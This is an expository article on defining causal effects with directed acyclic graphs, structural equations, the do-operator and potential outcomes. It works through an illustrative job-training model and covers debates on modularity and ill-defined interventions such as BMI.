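# Defining causal effects on a directed acyclic graph with do-operators and counterfactuals, including effects through mediators

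## Causal graphs, structural equations and a worked model

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what would happen to an outcome if someone acted on one of its causes. Its basic quantity, the causal effect, compares the outcomes the same people would have under two settings of a treatment. Often the only data come from people who chose their own treatment, which is a problem because people who take a treatment tend to differ from those who do not. The treatment may also work through several routes, so researchers must define whether "the effect" means the whole change in the outcome or only the part that comes through one route before they can measure it.

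Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the first problem with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. A higher employment rate among participants could therefore be due entirely to their education or motivation. If the programme also prepares people for a certificate, employers may hire participants because of the certificate or because of skills and contacts it does not record. The programme's overall effect on employment can therefore differ from the effect it would have if nobody got a certificate from it.

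*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses an older example with the same structure, borrowed from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate soil to raise oat yields. Fumigation kills eelworms, which helps the oats, and may also help or harm the plants directly. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, and they base the choice on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the resulting bias.

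Pearl (2010) explains in *The Foundations of Causal Inference* that a probability distribution describes how variables vary together under present conditions, but the laws of probability contain no rule for how that distribution would change if someone altered the conditions. That information has to come from causal assumptions, and a graph is one way to write them down.

### The graph and its vocabulary

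A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows between some of them and no path along the arrows from a node back to itself. In a causal DAG, an arrow means that one variable may affect another directly, without passing through any other variable in the graph. Greenland and Pearl (2017) note in *Causal Diagrams* that the effect may still pass through variables the graph leaves out.

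The variables in the job-training graph are high motivation (C), enrolment in the programme (A), the certificate (M) and employment (Y). The arrows are C → A, C → Y, A → M, A → Y and M → Y.

The parents of a node are the variables with arrows straight into it, so Y has the parents A, M and C. The descendants of a node are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards; those of A are M and Y. A path is any route from node to node that visits none of them twice, whichever way the arrows point. On a directed path all the arrows point forwards. A back-door path from A begins with an arrow into A. Three paths join A to Y:

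- A → Y, a directed path
- A → M → Y, a directed path
- A ← C → Y, a back-door path

A mediator is a variable in the middle of a directed path, as M is here. A confounder, roughly, is a variable that creates an association between treatment and outcome without being an effect of the treatment. Greenland and Pearl define it as a variable on an open non-directed path that ends with an arrow into the outcome (the next part explains "open"), and C meets this definition. A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet, like Y on the path M → Y ← C. A variable's role depends on the path, so one variable can have several roles in the same graph. Enrolment is a mediator on C → A → M and a common cause on M ← A → Y. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) proves that a node of an acyclic graph can be at most one of mediator, confounder and collider on the same path.

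Most of the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow allows a direct effect of any size, including zero, whereas a missing arrow means the direct effect is assumed to be exactly zero. The job-training graph has no arrow from C to M, so motivation is assumed to affect the certificate only through enrolment. That assumption is open to question, because motivated people may also study harder. A causal DAG must also include every common cause of any two of its variables. If aptitude affected both the certificate and the chance of a job, a graph without aptitude would be wrong.

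The graphical method does not check such claims. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*, call drawing the DAG the most important step and often the hardest, since all the later rules assume the drawing is correct. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens describes the method's answers as indirect because they depend on the researcher first supplying the full causal graph, and he complains that its textbooks rely on toy models. The job-training graph is also a toy model, so it can illustrate the definitions but is not evidence about real training programmes.

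### Which variables the graph makes independent

The rule for finding what a causal graph implies about data is called d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). It depends on what happens at the middle node of three small patterns.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Hartwig and colleagues give the example nutrition → height → playing basketball. Nutrition and playing basketball are associated in the population, but the association disappears among people of the same height if the chain is their only connection. In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as in A ← C → Y. For example, motivation affects both enrolment and employment, which makes them associated, but this source of association disappears among people with the same motivation. In both chains and forks, the path is open until the analyst holds the middle variable fixed.

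Conditioning on a collider, a variable affected by two others, can create an association between its causes. Sex and childhood nutrition both affect height, which gives no reason to expect them to be associated with each other. Among tall people, however, they are associated. Undernourished women are less likely to be tall than undernourished men, so a tall woman is more likely than a tall man to have eaten well as a child. Looking only at basketball players has a similar result, because playing basketball is a consequence of height.

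When two fair coins are tossed independently, the first has a 1/2 chance of showing tails, whatever the second shows. Suppose a truthful witness then reports at least one tail. The first coin must be tails if the second is heads, but still has a 1/2 chance of being tails if the second is tails. The report is a common effect of the two tosses, and conditioning on it makes them dependent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

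The full definition combines the three patterns. A set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of the following holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in S
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S

If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in any distribution that fits the graph.

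C and M are the only two variables in the job-training graph without an arrow between them. Four paths connect them. The set S = {A} blocks the chain C → A → M. The other three paths, C → Y ← M, C → A → Y ← M and C → Y ← A → M, are blocked because Y is a collider outside S. Motivation and the certificate are therefore independent given enrolment. The graph implies no other independence, so checking this one is the only way to test the graph with data on these four variables.

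An open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, because contributions along different paths can cancel. If the programme took up months that participants would otherwise have spent searching for jobs, the loss along A → Y could exactly offset the gain along A → M → Y, and enrolment would show no association with employment among equally motivated people. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

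### Splitting the joint distribution

The same information has an algebraic form. Probability theory lets anyone write the joint distribution of four variables as a product, taking them in any order:

P(c, a, m, y) = P(c) P(a | c) P(m | a, c) P(y | a, m, c)

The graph adds that M does not depend on C once A is known, so c drops out of the third factor:

P(c, a, m, y) = P(c) P(a | c) P(m | a) P(y | a, m, c)

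The product now has one factor for each variable, conditional on its parents. This is the factorisation of the distribution along the DAG, and every DAG has one of the same form. Four yes-or-no variables need 15 free probabilities in general, and this product needs slightly fewer, 1 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 13.

A factorisation does not make a graph causal. The first two factors, P(c) P(a | c), give the joint probability of C and A, which can also be written as P(a) P(c | a). The same distribution therefore factorises equally well along a graph with the arrow A → C in place of C → A. In that second graph motivation is a mediator, because enrolling raises people's motivation and motivation gets them jobs. Wang and colleagues call graphs that imply the same independences "Markov equivalent". An analyst could not tell which of these two graphs is right from any sample of the four variables, however large.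 A record showing that the interviewers measured motivation before anyone enrolled would settle the question.

### Structural equations

To say more than the distribution does, the model needs a claim about how each value comes about. A structural equation is a rule that fixes a variable from its parents and an error term, where the error stands for all the other influences on that variable. The job-training graph corresponds to four of them:

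- C = f_C(ε_C)
- A = f_A(C, ε_A)
- M = f_M(A, ε_M)
- Y = f_Y(A, M, C, ε_Y)

The functions may take any form. The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. Pearl's 2010 survey illustrates why this matters with the equation y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease and y is the severity of a symptom. Algebra allows the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, which reads as though the symptom caused the disease, but the arrow from x to y in the graph rules out that reading.

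On paper these equations look just like regressions. One difference lies in the error terms. A regression residual is what remains after fitting a line, and it is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables by construction. A structural error stands for real influences such as health or the local labour market, and these may well be correlated with the treatment. For a linear model with a standardised treatment X and outcome Y, Pearl gives the relation

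Cov(X, Y) = β + Cov(U_X, U_Y)

where β is the causal coefficient and the U terms are the errors. If β is zero and the errors have a covariance of 0.3, a regression finds a slope of 0.3 for a treatment that does nothing.

The equations are called "structural" because they are assumed to be autonomous, meaning that each describes a mechanism that stays the same when another is replaced. Suppose that a ministry stops people choosing for themselves and allocates training places by lottery. The lottery replaces the rule f_A, but if autonomy holds, f_M and f_Y are unchanged, and the model can be used to predict what happens in the new situation. A regression of Y on A, M and C summarises the population as it was before the lottery, without assuming autonomy. An intervention, written do(A=a), also replaces f_A, but with the constant a.

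Autonomy can fail. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter a patient's behaviour or how the outcome is recorded. In the training example, employers might stop valuing the certificate if the government enrolled everybody, which would change f_Y. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, answers such objections by putting the burden on whoever poses the question. If a policy has side effects, the analyst should ask about the policy and its side effects together, rather than pretend that it changes a single variable. This reply is logically fair, but it helps only an analyst who knows what the side effects are.

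Pearl (1995) also assumes that the error terms are mutually independent, and any outside factor that influences two variables must be included in the graph as a node. If the errors are independent and the graph has no cycles, the distribution generated by the equations factorises along the graph.

### Origins

These ideas developed in several fields whose researchers had little contact for decades. The geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918, and by 1920 he was using arrow diagrams to divide the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns among its causes: 42.2% to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities of development. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, records that the method needed causal knowledge as an input and drew little attention at first. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, in a Polish paper translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory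 to Agricultural Experiments*, gave every plot in a field an "unknown potential yield" for each crop variety, only one of which the experimenter sees. This was an early form of the potential outcome. The economist Trygve Haavelmo argued in 1943 that an economic equation describes a hypothetical experiment, and he predicted the result of a policy by changing one equation and keeping the rest. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended potential outcomes beyond randomised experiments; he says in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014) that he did not know of Neyman's definition until 1990. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), James Robins extended the approach to treatments that continue over time. He studied copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, who tended to leave the job, and so end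 their exposure, when they were in poor health. His method found harm that standard methods had missed. Pearl's 1995 paper then combined graphs, structural equations and interventions in one system.

### The job-training model in numbers

The following probabilities complete the model. They are illustrative and describe no actual programme.

| Variable | Meaning when it equals 1 | Parents | Probability that it equals 1 |
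|---|---|---|---|
| C | high motivation | none | 0.5 |
| A | enrolled in the programme | C | 0.8 if C=1; 0.2 if C=0 |
| M | holds the certificate | A | 0.8 if A=1; 0.3 if A=0 |
| Y | employed | A, M, C | see the next table |

| A | M | Probability of employment if C=0 | Probability of employment if C=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

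High motivation adds 0.3 to the probability of employment in every row. The certificate is associated with a probability of employment 0.4 higher among participants but only 0.2 higher among non-participants, 30% of whom obtain it. This interaction between programme and certificate will matter when the programme's effect is divided between its two routes.

The factorisation gives the probability of any combination of values as the product of the matching table entries. For example, the share of the population that is highly motivated, enrolled, certified and employed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288.

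The following structural equations produce these figures. Each error is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A is 1 when ε_A is below 0.2 + 0.6C, M is 1 when ε_M is below 0.3 + 0.5A, and Y is 1 when ε_Y is below the matching entry in the second table. Other functions would produce the same figures, because the tables fix how often each result occurs but not which individuals it happens to.

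Employment is a collider in this model because both motivation and the certificate affect it. Motivated participants make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the population and other participants 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so 80% of participants are highly motivated. This share is the same for participants with and without the certificate, as d-separation implies. Among participants who found work, however, the shares differ. The highly motivated share is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 86%, for those with a certificate. For those without one, it is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 91%. A participant who found work without the certificate probably had another advantage, which in this model is motivation. A researcher who recruited former participants through their employers would therefore find the certificate associated with lower motivation, although the two are unrelated among participants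 as a whole.

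## How the do-operator isolates a treatment

People who choose to enrol in a training programme find work more often partly because of who they are. The do-operator, written do(A=a), defines the effect of the programme itself by altering the model so that enrolment no longer depends on the person. For do(A=1) in the job-training model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the equation for enrolment, A = f_A(C, ε_A).
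2. Write the constant A = 1 in its place.
3. Keep every other equation, and the distribution of the errors, exactly as before.
4. Work out how the remaining variables are distributed in the new model.

The new model is:

- C = f_C(ε_C)
- A = 1
- M = f_M(1, ε_M)
- Y = f_Y(1, M, C, ε_Y)

Motivation and the errors still vary between people, so certificates and jobs vary too. P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is the share of the whole population that finds work in this new model. Pearl at first also wrote set(A=1) for this operation, and Wang and colleagues note that Robins had expressed the idea in 1986 as g = a.

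The vertical bar can make a do-expression look like an ordinary conditional probability. P(Y=1 | A=1) is the employment rate, under the original model, among people who chose to enroll. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes observing as passively filtering samples from an existing distribution, whereas intervening changes a mechanism and so produces a different distribution.

On the graph, the same operation removes every arrow into A and leaves all the others, which is why many authors call it "surgery". Here it removes only C → A, which breaks the back-door path A ← C → Y and leaves the directed paths A → Y and A → M → Y intact. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines the operation for any set of variables under the name "perfect intervention". Perfect interventions on different variables give the same model in either order, so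 an analyst who fixes both enrolment and the certificate need not say which was fixed first.

This definition also gives structural coefficients a causal meaning. In the linear equation y = βx + u, with errors that average zero, replacing the equation for x with the constant x₀ gives E[Y | do(X=x₀)] = βx₀. Pearl stresses that this holds whether or not the errors of X and Y are correlated. A treatment with β = 0 therefore has no effect under the do-operator, even if a regression of Y on X gives a nonzero slope.

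### The truncated factorisation

The operation has an equally simple form in terms of probabilities. The original model factorises as P(c) P(a | c) P(m | a) P(y | a, m, c). The altered model is also acyclic with independent errors, so its distribution factorises along the altered graph. Its factor for A equals 1 at the chosen value and 0 elsewhere, and the other factors are the old ones. The result is

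P(c, m, y | do(A=a)) = P(c) P(m | a) P(y | a, m, c)

For variables V₁, …, Vₙ in general, the truncated factorisation is

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A=a)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all Vᵢ other than A, with A = a

where paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents. Any combination of values in which A differs from a has probability zero. An intervention on several variables drops one factor for each.

Conditioning on enrolment gives a formula that looks almost the same:

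P(c, m, y | A=a) = P(c | a) P(m | a) P(y | a, m, c)

Only the first factor differs. The distribution of motivation is P(c | a) among people who enrolled, but P(c), as in the whole population, under the intervention. Equivalently, conditioning divides the joint probability by P(a), while intervening divides it by P(a | c). For example, highly motivated, enrolled, certified and employed people make up 0.288 of the population. Dividing by 0.5, the overall share enrolled, gives 0.576, the proportion of enrolled people who are highly motivated, certified and employed. Dividing by 0.8, the enrolment rate among the highly motivated, gives 0.36, the proportion of the population who would be all three if everyone enrolled.

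Several researchers arrived at this formula separately. Wang and colleagues credit Robins with introducing it in 1986 as the "g-computation algorithm formula", or g-formula for short. Peter Spirtes and colleagues later named it the manipulation theorem, and Pearl the truncation formula; Wang and colleagues treat both as independent rediscoveries. Pearl puts the history a little differently and calls the result "implicit" in Robins's work. A special case is much older. Summing over the certificate leaves

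P(y | do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(c) P(y | a, c)

which epidemiologists know as direct standardisation, a method that Wang and colleagues trace to 1844. The formula needs data on C; whether an analyst without such data could still find the effect is a separate question, that of identification.

### Seeing and doing in the job-training model

The table shows both calculations. The first two rows are calculated from the model's probabilities. For less motivated participants, for example, the chance of employment is 0.8 × 0.6 (with a certificate) + 0.2 × 0.2 (without one) = 0.52.

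| | A=1 | A=0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment if C=0 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Employment if C=1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Share with C=1 when people choose | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share with C=1 under do(A=a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Employment when people choose | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Employment under do(A=a) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Participants are 54 percentage points more likely to have a job than non-participants, but the programme accounts for only 36 of those points. The other 18 are bias from motivation. High motivation raises the probability of employment by 30 points, and 80% of participants are highly motivated, compared with 20% of non-participants, so the bias is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. Half of it arises because participants are more motivated than the population, and half because non-participants are less motivated.

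The do-operator isolates the treatment from its causes. Motivation still varies within the population: half the people are highly motivated, and they still find work more easily. But the mix is identical under do(A=1) and do(A=0), so motivation cannot contribute to the difference. The same is true of any other cause of A, measured or not, because none of them influences A once A's equation is removed. The effects of enrolment still occur. The share of people with a certificate is 80% under do(A=1) and 30% under do(A=0), and this contributes to the 0.36. An intervention on A alone therefore gives the total effect, including effects through mediators.

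Intervening on a variable does not change its causes. Overall, 50% of people are enrolled, compared with about 73% of certificate holders, so holding a certificate is evidence of enrolment. If a ministry gave everyone a certificate, do(M=1), the share enrolled would stay at 50%. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) states the general rule that a local intervention affects only the variable's descendants.

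The same paper also gives a version for policies that change how people come to be treated without forcing one value on everybody. The analyst replaces the factor P(a | c) with a new one instead of deleting it. Suppose an outreach campaign raises enrolment among less motivated people from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves enrolment among the highly motivated at 0.8. Overall employment then rises from 0.49 to 0.544. Because the effect is 0.36 in both motivation groups, the gain is 0.36 times the extra 15% of the population who enrol.

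### Comparison with a randomised trial

A randomised trial performs something close to this surgery on real people. When a lottery replaces f_A and everyone accepts the result, enrolment no longer depends on motivation, though it still varies between people, unlike under do(A=1). A has no parents in the model of the trial, and *From Dependence to Causation* notes that intervening on such a variable is the same as conditioning on it. The employment rates of winners and losers are therefore 0.67 and 0.31, apart from sampling error.

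Pearl (2018) argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that randomised trials have authority because they emulate the do-operator. This treats the do-operator as more basic than the trial, whereas one could instead regard do(A=a) as shorthand for a trial's result. The choice between these views matters whenever a trial is imperfect or impossible.

Even a perfectly random lottery can be imperfect in this sense, because its result may affect people in ways other than through enrolment. If disappointment lowered every loser's chance of finding work by 0.05, the measured employment rate among losers would be 0.26 instead of 0.31, and the estimated effect would be 0.41 instead of 0.36. Nancy Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, works out the problem for linear systems. Suppose one unit of R, the means of intervention, raises A by b, one unit of A raises Y by c, and R also raises Y by s along routes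 that avoid A. One unit of R then raises Y by bc + s. Dividing by b to recover the effect of A gives c + s/b, which equals c only if s is zero.

Randomising R makes the groups alike at the outset but does not remove s. Cartwright's example is the placebo effect. Besides delivering the drug, giving patients a medicine may make them feel cared for and optimistic. Medical researchers usually accept these feelings and give the control group something outwardly similar, so that the feelings arise in both groups and, with luck, cancel. A researcher who knew s from other evidence could subtract it instead. Under do(A=a), s is zero by definition, but an actual experiment needs either an argument for treating it as zero or a way to remove it.

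### Modularity

The procedure's prediction for real people depends on whether f_M and f_Y would actually stay unchanged, as step 3 assumes. This assumption is called autonomy, or modularity by many authors. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) quotes the philosopher James Woodward's version, in which each equation should represent a distinct mechanism, and mechanisms are distinct if each can in principle be changed independently of the others.

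*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) breaks the idea into several assumptions that can fail separately. One is that a mechanism responds only to the values of its inputs, not to features of the whole population such as the average of those values. Another is that mechanisms do not interact with each other. A third is that an intervention changes only the mechanisms it directly targets. According to the paper, systems that adapt to outside manipulation can violate this third assumption.

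The rule about averages would fail if employers valued the certificate less as more people held it. Enrolling everyone, do(A=1), would raise the share of holders from 55% to 80%. If the certificate's benefit to participants then fell from 0.4 to 0.2, employment would be 0.51 instead of the predicted 0.67. A small trial would not reveal this, because a few hundred extra certificates would hardly make them less scarce. Its estimate of 0.36 would be correct for its participants, but the ministry would be wrong to expect the same from a national programme. An analyst who foresaw the problem could add the share of certificate holders to the model as a variable.

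Cartwright doubts that modularity should be the default. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she writes that it "can – and generally does – fail". The main example in her 2001 paper is a toaster in which a lever pushes the rack open. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so nothing can move the rack without moving the lever while the toaster is intact. If every effect had to have a separate cause of its own, the lever would not count as moving the rack. She also describes a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing them all. A defender of universal modularity has to say either that nobody could build such a device or that its parts do not cause anything.

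The natural answer is that someone could undo the bolts. Cartwright reports a defence of this kind from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who says that a complete cause includes helping factors, and that two effects are unlikely to share all of them. She replies that the bolts are part of what makes it this toaster, and that without them it would be a different machine with different causal laws. The question was about this toaster, not about levers and racks in general. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, thanked her for exposing gaps in one of their earlier arguments and rebuilt it, though some of her criticisms did not persuade them.

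How much this affects the do-operator depends on which kind of modularity the operator needs. The toaster example is evidence against the idea that each effect has its own independent cause. Pearl's surgery instead assumes that a second system could exist with one law replaced and the rest intact. Cartwright recognizes the difference, and about this second assumption she says only that she knows of no reason to think suitable alternative systems are always possible.

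Cartwright's later example, a carburettor, is a stronger objection. The geometry of its chamber helps to fix the coefficients in several equations, since a good engineer makes one part do several jobs. Changing any of these equations means redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that surgery overrides an equation without changing its parameters. For example, two objects in free fall have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g. We cannot change g for only one of them, but we can catch the first object, adding a force that cancels gravity, so that a₁ = 0 while a₂ = g still holds. Similarly, a flow regulator could fix the flow of petrol without altering the chamber.

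This refutes the argument from shared parameters. It does not show that a hand or a regulator could be added to every system, but Pearl's more general defence is that neither is required. He writes that surgery is a symbolic operation, so it does not depend on what an experimenter can physically do. P(y | do(A=a)) is therefore well defined in any model with an equation for A, but whether it predicts the result of any real action is, in Pearl's words, "a totally different question".

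Cartwright raises this question for policy-makers, who want to know what will happen if a policy is actually put in place. A real policy never changes only the variable it is meant to change. One of her targets is Pearl's axiom of composition, under which forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. In the training model, do(A=1) therefore makes no difference to people who would have volunteered, but actually compelling them might well do so, for instance by souring their attitude to the course.

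Pearl answers with the example of smoking. A government can ban cigarette advertising, but no law or campaign can switch smoking off. He argues that scientists are still right to estimate the effect of smoking itself, because it is a stable biological fact, while the effect of an advertising ban depends on how people in a particular country respond to advertisements. If smoking did not cause cancer, we would know without a separate study that higher cigarette taxes would not prevent it. Pearl's and Cartwright's views do not really conflict here. A ministry about to introduce compulsory training needs an answer to Cartwright's question, and the effect under do(A=1) is one part of that answer.

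### Treatments that nobody can set directly

Some treatments have no obvious intervention. Observational studies have found a strong association between obesity and mortality, usually measuring obesity by body mass index (BMI), weight divided by the square of height. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that such studies never specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Different ways of changing BMI may lead to different mortality, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) gives exercise and liposuction as examples, and quotes Hernán and Taubman's description of the outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 as "too vague a concept". They see this as a failure of consistency, the assumption that people who have a BMI of 20 show the outcome they would have if someone set it to 20.

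A treatment with several versions raises the same difficulty in the job-training model. Suppose that in both motivation groups, half of participants take a full-time course, on which 90% earn the certificate, and half take a part-time course, on which 70% do. The average is still 80%, and every figure given so far stays the same. But enrolling everyone full-time would bring employment to 0.71, and enrolling everyone part-time would bring it to 0.63. The effect is 0.40 for the full-time course and 0.32 for the part-time course, and 0.36 applies only to an even mixture of the two. A ministry that expected 0.36 and expanded only the cheaper part-time course would get 0.32.

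A more sweeping position, "no causation without manipulation", holds that nothing is a cause unless someone could manipulate it. Pearl (2018) complains that this slogan has hardened into a dogma under which researchers may not call sex or race a cause. In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, he suggests that an experimenter studying hiring can instead change what employers believe about an applicant's gender. That works, but it changes the treatment from gender to perceived gender. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) does not regard the impossibility of intervening on race as insurmountable. It focuses instead on modularity, the requirement that each variable in a causal model have conceivable interventions that do not act on the others. Without such interventions, the effects of intervening on a variable are "hopelessly conflated with the intervention itself".

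Pearl replies that do(obesity=x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention, not to diet, exercise or surgery. The intervention sets obesity to x and disturbs nothing else, so the body responds to the new state as it always has. He imagines "Lady Nature" running the experiment. An analyst interested in a particular method can write do(diet=z) and observe what happens to obesity, but that is a different quantity. He argues that ordinary science routinely works this way. The pressure in a tyre changes only when its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas changes, yet people still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Doctors also discuss the effects of blood pressure without specifying what raised it.

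The tyre comparison is persuasive because a tyre's effect on the road depends on its pressure, not on how the air got in. BMI is a weaker case. Two people with a BMI of 30 can differ in how much of their weight is fat, and "set BMI to 30" does not specify which of the two to produce. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be a vector of many factors. He thereby concedes much of Hernán and Taubman's complaint about the studies they criticised, but not their conclusion that obesity itself has no well-defined effect. Recording which course each person took similarly removes the ambiguity in the training example.

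The requirement that an intervention be well defined is itself vague. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, accept that an intervention need not be humanly feasible to be well defined, and ask what does make it so. Exercising for at least half an hour a day could mean swimming or weightlifting, for half an hour or an hour, and each version may have a different effect on mortality. Nobody has given a general rule for how specific an intervention must be, so in practice researchers stop adding detail when they believe the remaining differences do not affect the outcome.

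That leaves the question of what do(x) is good for if nobody can carry it out. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives several uses. Suppose that a diet R affects life expectancy Y only by lowering cholesterol A, and that no unmeasured factor affects both cholesterol and life expectancy. Then

E[Y | do(R=r)] = Σ_a P(a | do(R=r)) E[Y | do(A=a)]

No one can set cholesterol directly, but people can follow a diet, and the formula for the diet's effect includes the effect of cholesterol. If cholesterol has no effect on length of life, neither does any diet that works only through cholesterol, including diets not yet devised. If a diet lengthens life by more than its effect on cholesterol can explain, the rest must come from side effects. An expression such as do(A=a) can also be a purely mathematical step. For example, one derivation of smoking's effect on cancer uses do(tar),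 an intervention on tar deposits in the lungs that no experimenter could make. Engineers similarly use complex numbers in calculations whose answers are real numbers.

Pearl also argues that such claims can be tested indirectly. Suppose people choose the diet partly for reasons that affect how long they live, but the diet acts only through cholesterol. The model then gives one estimate of the diet's effect from observational data alone, and a trial that randomises the diet gives another. If the two estimates disagree, at least one assumption in the model is false, and the claimed effect of cholesterol loses its support. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a wrong model can still predict the trial's result correctly.

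A more direct check is possible for obesity. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues. Researchers can randomise people to weight-loss programmes but not to weight loss, so a trial could assign participants to several programmes that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improved by a similar amount in all of them, weight loss itself would be the likely explanation, because the programmes would have little else in common. If people reached the same weight by different means and their health differed, a single figure for "the effect of weight" would mislead anyone choosing between the programmes.

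## Potential outcomes and counterfactuals on the same graph

The do-operator gives the share of people who would find work if everyone enrolled, but it does not identify those people. To ask about individuals, we need notation for one person's outcome under each treatment. The potential outcome Y(a) is the value Y would take for a given unit if A were set to a. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a person or a plot of land. In the job-training model, each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if they would have a job after enrolling, and Y(0) is 1 if they would have a job without enrolling.

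The individual causal effect for person i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). It equals 1 for someone who would find work only with the programme, −1 for someone who would find work only without it, and 0 for everyone else. Nobody can observe this difference, because a person either enrols or does not. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. According to Wang and colleagues, the potential-outcomes approach treats causal inference as a missing-data problem in which every unit lacks at least one of the two values.

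The average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so researchers can estimate the two terms from different people. In the job-training model, the average effect is 0.67 − 0.31 = 0.36. However, the median wage with training minus the median wage without it compares two distributions, and it need not equal the median of the individual effects.

### Deriving Y(a) from the structural equations

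Neyman and Rubin took potential outcomes as the starting point and did not define them in terms of anything else. A structural model makes it possible to derive them. Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, defines a unit's Y(a) as the solution for Y in the model altered by do(A=a), with the unit's own error terms. In the job-training model this gives

M(a) = f_M(a, ε_M)

Y(a) = f_Y(a, M(a), C, ε_Y)

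The error ε_A has dropped out. It helps to determine which potential outcome a person actually experiences, but not what either of them is.

A woman with low motivation has errors ε_A = 0.1, ε_M = 0.5 and ε_Y = 0.4. She enrols, because 0.1 is below her threshold of 0.2. She earns the certificate, because 0.5 is below 0.8, and she finds work, because 0.4 is below 0.6. If we set A to 0 and keep her errors, the threshold for the certificate falls to 0.3, so she does not earn it, and the threshold for employment falls to 0.1, so she does not find work. Her individual effect is therefore 1. A man with the same motivation and the same ε_Y, but with ε_M = 0.9, would not earn the certificate even if he enrolled. He would be unemployed either way, so his effect is 0.

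Wang and colleagues work in the reverse direction, building structural equations from potential outcomes by letting each error term be the list of a unit's responses. For the certificate, the list is the pair M(0), M(1), and the function f_M returns the entry that matches A. Under the equations given earlier, 30% of people would obtain a certificate whether or not they enrolled, 50% would obtain one only if they enrolled, and 20% would not obtain one in either case.

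Each language can be translated into the other, so the choice is partly a matter of convenience. An analyst of a randomised trial may need only Y(1) and Y(0), without describing how the other variables arise. In an observational study, someone has to judge whether enrolment is independent of Y(0) given motivation. Pearl argues that people find this very hard to judge directly and do better when asked what causes what.

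### Consistency, composition and no interference

Potential outcomes would be no use without a link to the data. Consistency, the assumption at issue in the obesity debate, provides that link: a unit that in fact received A=a shows the outcome Y(a). For a yes-or-no treatment this means

Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0)

so the data contain Y(1) for participants and Y(0) for everyone else. In a structural model consistency is a theorem, since replacing f_A with the value it would have produced anyway changes nothing. In the potential-outcomes framework it is an assumption, and a treatment with several versions can violate it. (Statisticians also call an estimator "consistent" when it converges on the true value, which is an unrelated idea.)

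Composition, the axiom that Cartwright questioned, applies the same reasoning to a mediator. Let Y(a, m) be the outcome if A were set to a and M to m. Then

Y(a) = Y(a, M(a))

The woman in the example would earn the certificate if she enrolled, so enrolling her and also handing her a certificate has the same result as only enrolling her. Replacing M(a) with M(a') in this formula gives a nested counterfactual, which is used in later definitions of direct and indirect effects.

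Pearl combines composition with one other rule, effectiveness: a variable set to a value has that value, whatever other variables are set. He reports that no further rules are needed to connect potential outcomes from an acyclic model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a third rule, reversibility, which matters for systems with feedback but follows from composition in acyclic models.

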